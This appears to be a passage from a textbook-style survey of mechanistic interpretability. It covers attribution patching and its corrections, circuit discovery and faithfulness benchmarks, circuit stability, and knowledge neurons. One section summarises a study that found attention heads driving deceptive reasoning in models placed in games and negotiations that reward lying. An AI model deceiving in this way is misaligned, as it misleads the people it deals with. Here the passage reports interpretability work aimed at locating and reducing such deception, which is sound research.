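Nanda recommends using the estimates to generate hypotheses and then checking the highest-scoring components with real patches. This catches scores that are too high, but a component whose score is too low is never checked, so underestimates are the more serious problem. Kramár and colleagues identified two common causes of these underestimates.

Saturated attention is one case where the linear estimate fails. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the first position's attention score is 6 higher than the second's. The softmax then gives the first position a weight of 0.998. Replacing its key with the one from the contrasting prompt makes the scores equal, and the weight drops to 0.5, a true change of about −0.498. But the softmax is nearly flat at the starting point, with a slope of 0.0025, so the linear estimate is $-6 \times 0.0025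 = -0.015$, which is about 34 times too small.

Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the softmax with the patched query or key. They then multiply the actual change in the attention weights by the gradient with respect to those weights. The method uses a linear approximation only for the rest of the network. The correction for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

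The other cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, as −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

GradDrop addresses this by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose the component in this example is in the first layer of a four-layer model, and its whole indirect effect passes through the third. Blocking the third layer leaves only the direct effect, which is 1. Blocking the second or fourth gives an estimate of 0.01, and blocking the component's own layer gives 0. GradDrop divides the sum by one less than the number of layers, which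 gives $1.02/3 = 0.34$. This overstates the true effect of 0.1, but it makes the component much more likely to be checked exactly.

The evidence for cancellation is suggestive. In one test, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three badly underestimated neurons. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, as one would expect if a later layer had cancelled most of the direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between its indirect effects.

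AtP\* combines attribution patching with both corrections. Kramár and colleagues tested it on the Pythia family of language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted how many runs each method needed to find and verify the components with the largest true effects. Ordinary attribution patching beat the alternatives, which patched components one at a time, in groups or in random subsets. AtP\* was better at finding the components that ordinary attribution patching missed. For attention in the largest model on the Barcelona prompt, most of the improvement came from recomputing the softmax.

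GradDrop requires an extra backward pass for each layer, and it helped less when effects were averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. The AtP\* paper therefore recommends the full AtP\* method for a single pair of prompts, and ordinary attribution patching for neurons when averaging over many pairs. Its tests measured whether the methods ranked components correctly, not whether the estimated effects had the right size.

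Neither correction guarantees that AtP\* finds every important component. To estimate what it might have missed, Kramár and colleagues set aside the top-ranked components and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that don't. They then use a statistical test to put an upper limit on the size of any missed effect. The test assumes that the effects of the components in a subset roughly add up.

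### Curvature in the later layers

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to curvature, meaning that the gradient changes as the activation moves from $a$ to $a + \delta$. Taylor's theorem gives the largest term that the linear estimate leaves out:

$$\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the activation. For small patches, the remainder shrinks with the cube of the patch's size.

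For $M(a) = a^2$ with $a = 1$ and $\delta = 1$, the true effect is $2^2 - 1^2 = 3$. The gradient at 1 is 2, so attribution patching estimates 2. The second derivative is also 2, so the second-order correction is $\tfrac12 \times 2 \times 1^2 = 1$, which brings the estimate to exactly 3.

The size of the correction relative to the estimate also serves as a warning. Zhang and Wang call this ratio the reliability score:

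$$R = \frac{|\delta^{\mathsf T} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

In the example, $R = 2/(2 \times 2) = 0.5$, so the missing term is half as large as the estimate. A score near 0 suggests the estimate is accurate, while a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate, so even the sign of the effect is in doubt. Computing the score doesn't require an exact patch.

One can compute the second-order correction without the full Hessian by taking the dot product of the gradient and $\delta$, differentiating the result again, and multiplying by $\delta$. This adds a backward pass for each component, so correcting every head is much slower than ordinary attribution patching.

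The remainder can also be large for large patches. If $M(a) = a^3$, with $a$ and $\delta$ again equal to 1, the true effect is 7, the linear estimate is 3, and the correction adds 3, which leaves an error of 1. Dividing the patch into two equal steps and applying the correction at each gives $2.25 + 4.5 = 6.75$, with an error of 0.25. In general, dividing a patch into $K$ equal steps reduces the bound on the error by a factor of $K^2$.

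Correcting with only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function would take less computation, but Zhang and Wang found that it doesn't work. In three model families, the curvature of the whole route from the neuron to the output was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the local value produced errors of more than 750%. They argue that AtP\* and GIM are inadequate for the same reason, but their main comparison omits AtP\* because AtP\* scores components at a different level of detail.

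#### How much the correction helps

The comparison measures the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. These are some of the results for attention heads:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Correction, one step | Correction, five steps | Integrated Gradients, ten steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% | 54.71% |
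| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | Too slow | 30.56% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% | 34.07% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% | 40.57% | 77.68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | Too slow | 71.35% |

The name task is the one with John and Mary. Integrated Gradients here follows the line from $a$ to $a + \delta$ separately for each head. This would have taken about 25 days on one GPU for each Llama task.

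The correction works very well for names in GPT-2 and Llama, but it barely helps with facts in Llama, where the error is still almost 49%. The factual prompts differed from their contrasting prompts by one random token, a less careful contrast than Barcelona and Beijing. This may partly explain the error, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a task about comparing years used the same kind of replacement and the five-step correction still reduced Llama's error from 19.51% to 6.51%. Researchers looking for the heads behind a fact therefore can't rely on the corrected scores alone.

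On Pythia, the one-step correction more than doubled the error because the patches were too large for it. Using five steps undid this increase, but smaller steps reduced the error little further. By completeness, Integrated Gradients should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows, and so should the multi-step correction. Yet with about four times as much computation, both still had errors of about 18%, so the step size may not be the only problem.

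Zhang and Wang found that GIM was less accurate than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. But they say this doesn't count against the other purpose of its propagation rules, which is to find circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour.

Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 (L4H11) helps detect that a name has occurred twice. It ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Someone who checked only the top 20 would have missed it. Its reliability score of 1.32 was a clear warning that the estimate might be wrong, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

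Since the correction takes extra passes for each component, Zhang and Wang suggest applying it only where the reliability score is high. On GPT-2's name task, this kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. However, the score produces many false positives. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

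### Learning the errors from exact measurements

The second-order correction calculates each component's error from derivatives. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) introduces Guided-AP, which instead patches some components exactly and uses their errors to correct the estimates for the others.

Guided-AP relies on many components having errors of the same sign within a single prompt. It patches a sample of components with both small and large estimates, takes the median error, and adds it to every estimate it hasn't checked. Suppose three sampled components have true effects that exceed their estimates by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40. The median is 0.03, so an unchecked estimate of 0.10 becomes 0.13. The mean would have added 0.15 because of the one component with an error of 0.40. Guided-AP then uses its remaining exact patches on the components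 with the largest estimates.

In Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP with exact patches for 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same running time only to check the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative, because the correction increased the error in eight of nine settings when the median came from the components with the largest estimates. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so Guided-AP's benefit was more accurate estimates of the other neurons' effects.

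Correcting errors that recur across prompts gives the larger gains. If attribution patching underestimates a head's effect on one factual prompt, it often does so on others. Guided-AP measures these errors on a set of calibration prompts and adds each head's average error to its average estimate on new prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error in the estimated average effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, without any exact patches on the new prompts. The calibration measurements covered only 13% to 18% of the heads.

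The estimates are still useful despite their errors. In every setting, ignoring them and using the average of the exact calibration measurements as the answer produced 5.8 to 14.9 times as much error as correcting them with the same measurements.

The learned correction can also make the estimates worse. On the name task, it increased the error of the average effects by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues suggest selection bias as a likely reason, because they measured heads on the calibration prompts where the estimates were largest. Suppose attribution patching is right about a head's effect on nine prompts and overestimates it by 0.4 on a tenth, so the average estimate is 0.04 too high. If the calibration includes only the tenth prompt, Guided-AP subtracts 0.4 and the average ends up 0.36 too low.

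Zhang and colleagues project that, where the learned correction helped, calibration becomes worthwhile only after 500 to 2,700 prompts. For shorter analyses, they found it better to use the computation for exact patches.

### Screening and confirmation

Researchers often use gradients to choose candidates and exact patches to test them. This approach also works for weights. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copy the weights of a head or neuron from a model trained to follow instructions into the base model it came from. They patch weights because a component with an important activation may only be passing on what earlier components computed. They test heads with exact patches. Because there are far more neurons, they first screen those by multiplying each change in weight by its gradient, then confirm the top candidates with exact patches.

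Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, screened for heads involved in deception. They gave four reasoning models tasks that reward deception, such as a card game where players can lie about the cards they put down. They sampled many continuations after each sentence of a model's reasoning to find sentences that made a deceptive outcome much more likely. They then paired each of these sentences with an honest continuation from the same point and ranked the heads by attribution patching.

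They then patched the top-ranked heads together, replacing their activations with those from the honest continuation. Using examples from the card game, they chose the smallest set of heads that at least halved the probability of the deceptive sentence. This set contained between 0.8% and 8.3% of the heads, depending on the model. On new examples from the game, patching the chosen heads reduced the probability by 45.5% to 75.4%. In four other situations, including selling a used car and negotiating a job offer, the reduction was 30.7% to 77.3%. Patching the same number of random heads usually reduced the probability by less than 15%.

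These results are strong evidence that the selected heads affect how likely the model is to write the deceptive sentence, and that the screening did much better than chance. They don't show that patching makes the model honest, because a model that is less likely to write one sentence may still deceive in another way.

Exact patches can also show that the screening has failed. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They changed the instructions, for example from "left" to "right", estimated the effect of each layer by attribution patching, and patched selected layers exactly. The correlation between the estimated and exact effects was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 for π0.5, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

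When Wulff and Cangelosi reversed a direction in the instruction to π0.5, the estimates were close to zero or slightly positive in several layers where the exact effect was strongly negative. They suggest saturation as a possible cause. They patched the attention output of a whole layer in both models, so the component's size alone doesn't explain why the estimates worked for only one model.

The estimates guided the choice of which layers to patch in π0.5, so the exact tests provide little evidence about whether the screening missed important layers. Patching a random sample of the low-ranked layers would help check this.

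## From component scores to circuits

Scores for individual heads and neurons show which parts of a model matter for an answer, but not how those parts work together. A circuit also includes the connections between them. Each component of a transformer takes as input the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so it is connected to every one of them. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 such connections, even if each feed-forward sublayer is treated as a single component.

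Researchers usually turn scores into a circuit in four steps:

1. Score every connection by how much the target output would change if that connection alone carried its activation from a contrasting prompt.
2. Keep the connections with the largest scores, whether positive or negative.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, but let every other connection carry its activation from the contrasting prompt.
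4. Measure how much of the original behaviour survives.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, include a factual task in which GPT-2 Small reads "Tirana, the capital of" and should continue with "Albania". The contrasting prompt names another capital, such as Brasilia. The target output is the logit for the right country minus the logit for the contrasting one. It averages 6.12 on the original prompts and −6.72 on the contrasting ones. If a circuit alone gives a difference of 4.2, its faithfulness is

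$$\frac{4.2 - (-6.72)}{6.12 - (-6.72)} = 0.85$$

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit reproduces the model's average behaviour on the task, and 0 means the model behaves as if it had been given the contrasting prompt.

### Edge attribution patching

To avoid a separate run for every connection, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used attribution patching to estimate all the effects at once, a method they call edge attribution patching (EAP). The score of the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ is

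$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\nabla_v M$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and contrasting prompts, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient of the target output with respect to the input of $v$. One component therefore gets a separate score for each destination. If its output changes by $(1, 0)$ and the gradients at two later heads are $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 3)$, the connection to one head scores 2 and the connection to the other scores 0.

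Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC, an automated method that removes connections after testing them with exact patches. They used three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out. EAP recovered the known circuit better than ACDC on two of them, although its estimates for individual connections were poor. On a task that involved completing a Python function's documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects. Running ACDC on the connections that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone.

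EAP takes its gradient only at the original prompt, so it misses connections whose effect has saturated there. EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, applies the remedy from Integrated Gradients:

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v M\Big(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the token embeddings of the two prompts. The path runs between the prompts instead of between two activations of one component, so all the connections share the same $m$ backward passes. Hanna and colleagues used $m = 5$.

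On the capitals task, EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful than EAP's by at least 0.2 at every circuit size. The difference was larger on subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP gave a low score to the connection from the embeddings to the first feed-forward sublayer, which is essential for this task, and its circuits had no faithfulness until they contained about 1,000 connections. But on the task of choosing between two names, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on exact patches soon passed 0.8.

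On average, EAP-IG estimated the exact effects hardly more accurately than EAP, but it ranked the few most important connections better. Averaging the gradients at the two prompts, with no points in between, worked about as well as EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement. Most of the benefit therefore comes from not relying on the gradient at a single prompt.

### Why overlap can mislead

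Syed and colleagues judged EAP by its overlap with known circuits. Hanna and colleagues show that a circuit can have high overlap and still be unfaithful. For the name task, they took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the components in the circuit researchers had found by hand. Its faithfulness was 0. The equivalent circuit for a task about comparing years had a faithfulness of 0.51. Overlap counts every component equally, so it can be high even if a circuit fails because it lacks one essential link.

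Overlap is also symmetric, so it cannot show that one circuit works better on another's task than the reverse. In another of their tasks, the model completes "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems". The circuits for categories and capitals had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. The category circuit was much larger, which probably helped it with other tasks. Zhang and Wang's second-order correction recovers more of the known heads on two tasks, but this is only weak evidence that it finds better circuits, because recovery of known heads also measures overlap and not faithfulness.

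High faithfulness doesn't guarantee that a circuit is complete. Suppose three components contribute 4, 1 and −1 to a logit difference of 4. A circuit with only the first has a faithfulness of 1, yet it omits two components that affect the logit difference.

### Circuits of learned features

A circuit made of heads and whole sublayers can be faithful and still explain little, because each part may do many unrelated things. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) therefore used sparse autoencoder features as the components. They estimated each feature's effect with a variant of Integrated Gradients that moves the activations of one sublayer at a time between their values on the two prompts. The computation required grows with the model's depth, but it is far less than patching thousands of features separately would take.

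Interpretable features also make a circuit easier to act on. Marks and colleagues had a person look through a classifier's circuit and pick out features irrelevant to the task. A classifier of professions, for instance, shouldn't need a feature that responds to "she". Removing the irrelevant features made the classifier generalize better. This improvement is evidence that the circuit contained features the classifier used, but it doesn't show that the circuit was complete.

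In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic replaced the model's feed-forward sublayers with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to approximate their outputs using a few active features, each of which can write to several later layers. They then drew an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the output logits, and error terms for what the transcoder does not reproduce. Each connection shows the direct effect of one node on another.

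To calculate the direct effects of earlier nodes on a feature, the method holds the attention weights and normalization divisors fixed at their values for the given prompt. The feature's input is then a sum of contributions from those nodes, so Gradient × Input gives the direct effects exactly.

Anthropic's researchers used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Reaching the answer, Austin, takes two steps. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly, but more weakly. Suppose the feature that promotes "Austin" receives 3 from Texas, 2 from capitals and 1 directly from Dallas. Halving the Texas feature's activation would then lower the total input to the "Austin" feature from 6 to 4.5.

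That prediction is about the replacement model with its attention held fixed, so the researchers also had to intervene on the original model. When they swapped the Texas features for California features, the original model answered "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence for the intermediate step than the graph alone.

#### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph can show that a head carried information about Texas from the word "Dallas" to the end of the prompt. Because it holds the attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does, it can't show why the head attended to "Dallas". For some behaviours, where a head attends is the main thing to explain. In the name task, certain heads copy whichever name they attend to. A graph would show "Mary" passing through such a head to the output, but the model chose "Mary" over "John" because of where the head attended.

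The graphs are also hard to read when a feature's role is to suppress an answer. Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Other groups can check such results with *circuit-tracer*, a public library that computes the graphs and runs the interventions. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe replications by researchers at five organizations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

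### A score for every circuit size

A circuit's faithfulness depends on its size, so comparing two methods at one size can favour either. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced, tests circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections. At each size it computes

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component replaced. Plotting $f$ against size gives the faithfulness curve, which the benchmark summarizes in two ways. The area under the curve, called CPR, is higher when circuits favour the right answer more strongly. The area between the curve and the line $f = 1$, called CMD, is lower when circuits behave more like the model. If leaving out components that oppose the right answer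 raises $f$ from 1 to 1.5, CPR improves and CMD gets worse.

These are some of the CMD results, where 0 is best:

| Method | GPT-2 Small, names | Qwen2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact patches | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

Exact patches did much worse than their gradient approximations on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they could run exact patches only on fewer examples. But more examples might not be enough, because exact patches, like Occlusion-1, measure the effect of one replacement at a time, while the benchmark replaces many connections together.

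### Learning the order

Matryoshka Attribution, the method of Arora and colleagues, trains the ranking on circuits of all sizes. Every component starts with a score of 0. Each training step picks a random size $k$ and a pair of prompts, and gives component $i$ the weight

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$$

where $s_i$ is its score, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $c_k$ is a constant that makes the weights add up to $k$. The component's activation becomes a blend, with a share $\alpha_i$ of the value it computes in this run and the rest from the contrasting prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer.

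For example, scores of 2, 0 and −1 give weights of 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10 for $k = 1$, and 0.93, 0.66 and 0.41 for $k = 2$. A larger $k$ raises every weight without changing their order, so each circuit contains all the smaller ones.

The first training step recovers Gradient × Input. With all scores at 0, each of the $n$ components has the same weight, $t = k/n$. Let $g_i$ be component $i$'s Gradient × Input score on the blended run, with its activation from the contrasting prompt as the baseline. If the target output is the logit difference, the score changes in proportion to

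$$t(1 - t)\,(g_i - \bar g)$$

where $\bar g$ is the average over all components. Subtracting the average doesn't change the order, so after one step the ranking is the same as that of Gradient × Input. Averaged over all values of $k$, the step gives a form of Integrated Gradients that counts the middle of the path most. In later steps the scores differ, so each gradient comes from a run in which the low-ranked components are already mostly replaced. This is closer to how the benchmark tests a circuit.

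Matryoshka Attribution scored an average CPR of 5.6 on the benchmark's leaderboard, which uses a secret test set. The runner-up scored 1.95. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1, so 5.6 means that the circuits favoured the right answer far more strongly than the model does. It also means that their CMD would be at least 4.6, much worse than a random order. This is a very good result for finding components that support an answer, but it isn't evidence that the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour.

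Arora and colleagues themselves criticize CPR, pointing out that a random ordering already scores about 0.25. Its faithfulness stays near 0 until the circuit contains half the connections, then rises to 1 when it contains all of them, so the area under the curve is about $0.5 \times (0 + 1)/2 = 0.25$. Circuits with up to 10% of the connections, which are the ones people can hope to understand, cover only a tenth of the axis.

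Compactness, a proposed measure, records how often a circuit still ranks the right answer above the contrasting one. It uses a logarithmic scale for circuit size, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%. By this measure, Matryoshka Attribution either beat Integrated Gradients or came close behind, depending on the kind of component. Its lead is much smaller when small circuits count for more.

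### Would another sample give the same circuit?

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested whether EAP-IG finds the same circuit when a task's prompts are resampled. For each task, they drew 100 random samples of the prompts, with replacement, and found a circuit for each sample. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. At that level, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, at which two circuits of equal size share about 89%.

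Some of this variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of a connection varied between prompts by about half its average size. EAP's estimates varied more, often by more than their average.

The choice of settings mattered too. On the year-comparison task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, one variant's circuit had an overlap of only 0.086 with the most typical circuit. However, these circuits had between 10 and 33 connections, and circuits of such different sizes can't overlap much. Many of the circuits also reproduced the full model's behavior poorly. On the name task, their answers differed from the full model's for at least 69% of the prompts. The instability is therefore weaker evidence about circuits that work well.

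Better selection may help. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, found that combining several methods or filtering out components with unstable effects was particularly effective.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces some of the instability to EAP-IG's formula, which multiplies the average gradient by the whole change in an activation, as if the activation changed at a steady rate between the two prompts. The paper's method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the activation during that step.

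Suppose the input $x$ moves from 0 to 1, and the output is the sum of two branches. One branch computes $a = x^2$ and contributes $a^2$, while the other contributes $0.8x$.

| Branch | Effect of an exact patch | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2$, where $a = x^2$ | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| $0.8x$ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

EAP-IG ranks the branches in the wrong order. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP always ranks such separate branches correctly. In their tests on samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with similar faithfulness.

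Wu and colleagues also found that faithfulness can vary greatly between prompts because it divides the circuit's result by the full model's, which can be close to zero. If the full model's behaviour on one prompt is a difference of 0.001 and the circuit gives 0.021, the faithfulness is 21, although the two differ by only 0.02.

Circuits still depended on wording even with a better formula. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within a group and almost none between groups. Méloux and colleagues had found a fairly high overlap of 0.799 when they paraphrased prompts, but they averaged scores over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual templates.

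A circuit found with "The capital of Ireland is" may not be the one the model uses for "Dublin is the capital of", or even for another wording of the same question. This matters when circuits are used to control a model. Wu and colleagues took a circuit that favoured plural verbs on one prompt and patched it on another, and the model favoured singular verbs instead.

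## Finding the neurons that express a fact

Circuits depend on wording, which is a particular problem when studying facts, because a fact such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland stays the same however the question is phrased. The best-known attribution method for facts therefore scores neurons on several wordings and keeps the neurons that score highly on most of them. It searches only the feed-forward sublayers, on the theory that they work like a memory.

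### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Each neuron in a feed-forward sublayer has two lists of weights, one from each of the sublayer's matrices. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, call the first list the neuron's key $k_i$ and the second its value $v_i$. Leaving out biases, the sublayer computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \phi(x \cdot k_i)$$

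The better the residual stream $x$ matches a neuron's key, the higher the neuron's activation $m_i$, and the more of its value the neuron adds to the stream. If a neuron's key matched questions about Ireland's capital and its value raised the logit for "Dublin", the neuron would work like a lookup table entry.

To find out what trained keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They collected the 25 pieces of text that activated each neuron most, and graduate students looked for patterns in these texts. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. The lower layers had mostly surface patterns. One neuron, for example, responded to text ending in "substitutes". Patterns in the upper layers had more to do with meaning, such as text about television shows.

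The values were harder to match to the keys. Multiplying a value by the unembedding matrix ranks tokens by how strongly the value promotes them. In the first ten layers, the top token almost never matched the word that followed the neuron's most activating text. In the upper layers, they matched for at most 3.5% of neurons, though this is far above chance.

Predictions also depended on many neurons at once. A typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron. The formula for keys and values is exact, but most entries in this memory are general patterns, and few look like records of single facts.

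### Knowledge attribution, step by step

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed that a few feed-forward neurons express a given fact. They studied BERT, a language model that fills in a blank using the text on both sides. Their version has 12 layers with 3,072 feed-forward neurons each, or 36,864 in total.

For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is …", let $P(w)$ be the probability of "Dublin" when one neuron's activation at the blank is set to $w$. If the neuron's actual activation is $\bar w$, its score is

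$$\bar w\int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar w)\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \frac{\bar w}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} P'\Big(\frac{k}{20}\,\bar w\Big)$$

This is Integrated Gradients applied to a single neuron, with a baseline of zero and 20 steps. By completeness, the score is approximately $P(\bar w) - P(0)$. If the probability of "Dublin" is 0.50 normally and 0.38 with the neuron set to zero, the score is about 0.12.

The full procedure for one fact has four steps:

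1. Write several prompts that express the fact in different words.
2. Score every neuron on every prompt.
3. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score.
4. Keep only the neurons that pass step 3 on more than a set share of the prompts, initially 70%.

The last step should remove neurons that respond to something else in a prompt, such as its grammar. These made-up scores show how it works:

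| Prompt | Threshold | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Ireland is …" | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| "Ireland's capital is …" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| "… is the capital of Ireland" | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| "Ireland has its capital in …" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Neuron A passes on all four prompts and neuron B on three, so the procedure keeps both. Neuron C has the highest score on the third prompt but passes only on the two that contain "capital of", so the procedure drops it. In BERT, the search for neurons that express the fact linking Ireland and Dublin selected two, number 2141 in layer 9 and number 1122 in layer 10.

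Following the formula literally would take 20 backward passes for each neuron and prompt, or 6.6 million for a fact with nine prompts. Dai and colleagues report an average of 13.3 seconds per fact, so their program almost certainly scaled many neurons together. If so, the scores within a group add up to the effect of silencing the whole group, and a neuron's score may differ from the effect of silencing it alone.

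For each relation, Dai and colleagues raised or lowered the 70% threshold in steps of 5 percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The small average is therefore not evidence that BERT needs only a few neurons to express a fact.

### The BERT experiment

Dai and colleagues ran the search for 27,738 facts, using 253,448 prompts that covered 34 relations. They found 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact on average, mostly in the top layers. They then silenced these neurons by setting their activations to zero, or amplified them by doubling the activations. For comparison, they did the same to neurons selected by activation instead of attribution.

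| Neurons selected by | Change in the answer's probability when silenced | Change when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | −29.03% | +31.17% |
| Activation | −1.47% | −1.27% |

The changes are relative to the original probability, so a 29% fall would take "Dublin" from 0.50 to about 0.35, which might still leave it as the most likely answer.

The experiment shows that attribution scores identify neurons whose silencing affects BERT's prediction. This is close to what the scores already estimate, so it is weak evidence of where BERT stores the fact. Activation was also a weak baseline, because it selected many of the same neurons whatever the fact. Two facts with different relations shared 1.92 neurons on average when Dai and colleagues selected by activation, but 0.09 when they selected by attribution. Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 neurons selected by attribution,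 so some of the neurons for Dublin probably relate to capitals in general.

A separate test used sentences from the web. Knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 in sentences that named both the subject and the object, with the object blanked out, and 0.019 in sentences that named only the subject, with a random word blanked out. This shows that the neurons respond to more than the wording of the original prompts. However, because only the first group had the answer blanked out, a neuron that responded whenever the context called for a city name would also have passed the test.

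Comparing sentences with the same missing word is more informative. The two Ireland neurons had an average activation of 6.36 in a sentence that described Dublin as Ireland's capital and largest city, and 1.27 in one that described it as an iconic destination. This is the expected pattern for neurons that express the capital relation, but Dai and colleagues show such examples for only three facts.

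They also tried to change facts by editing the neurons' value vectors, subtracting the embedding of the old answer and adding eight times the embedding of a new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited the same number of random neurons. But adding a word's embedding to the value vector of any strongly active neuron could make the model more likely to predict that word, whether or not the neuron had held the old answer. The comparison with random neurons doesn't rule this out, because those neurons may hardly be active on the prompt.

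### Generative models and longer answers

Today's chatbots produce text from left to right, but BERT does not. The original method handles only single-word answers, and Dai and colleagues note that longer ones would need an extension. In a generative model, one option is to use the summed log probabilities of all the answer's tokens as the target output. Scoring only the first token is simpler but can be misleading. If the answer is "Torvalds" and its first token is "Tor", a neuron that promotes "Tor" may have nothing to do with the creator of Linux.

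The amount of computation is another obstacle, since Llama-7B has about 350,000 feed-forward neurons. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoid gradients and score neurons from a single forward pass. If $h$ is the residual stream just before the feed-forward sublayer's contribution, the score of a neuron with activation $m$ and value $v$ for the answer $y$ is

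$$\log p(y \mid h + m v) - \log p(y \mid h)$$

Here the unembedding matrix and softmax turn the stream into probabilities immediately, without running the later layers.

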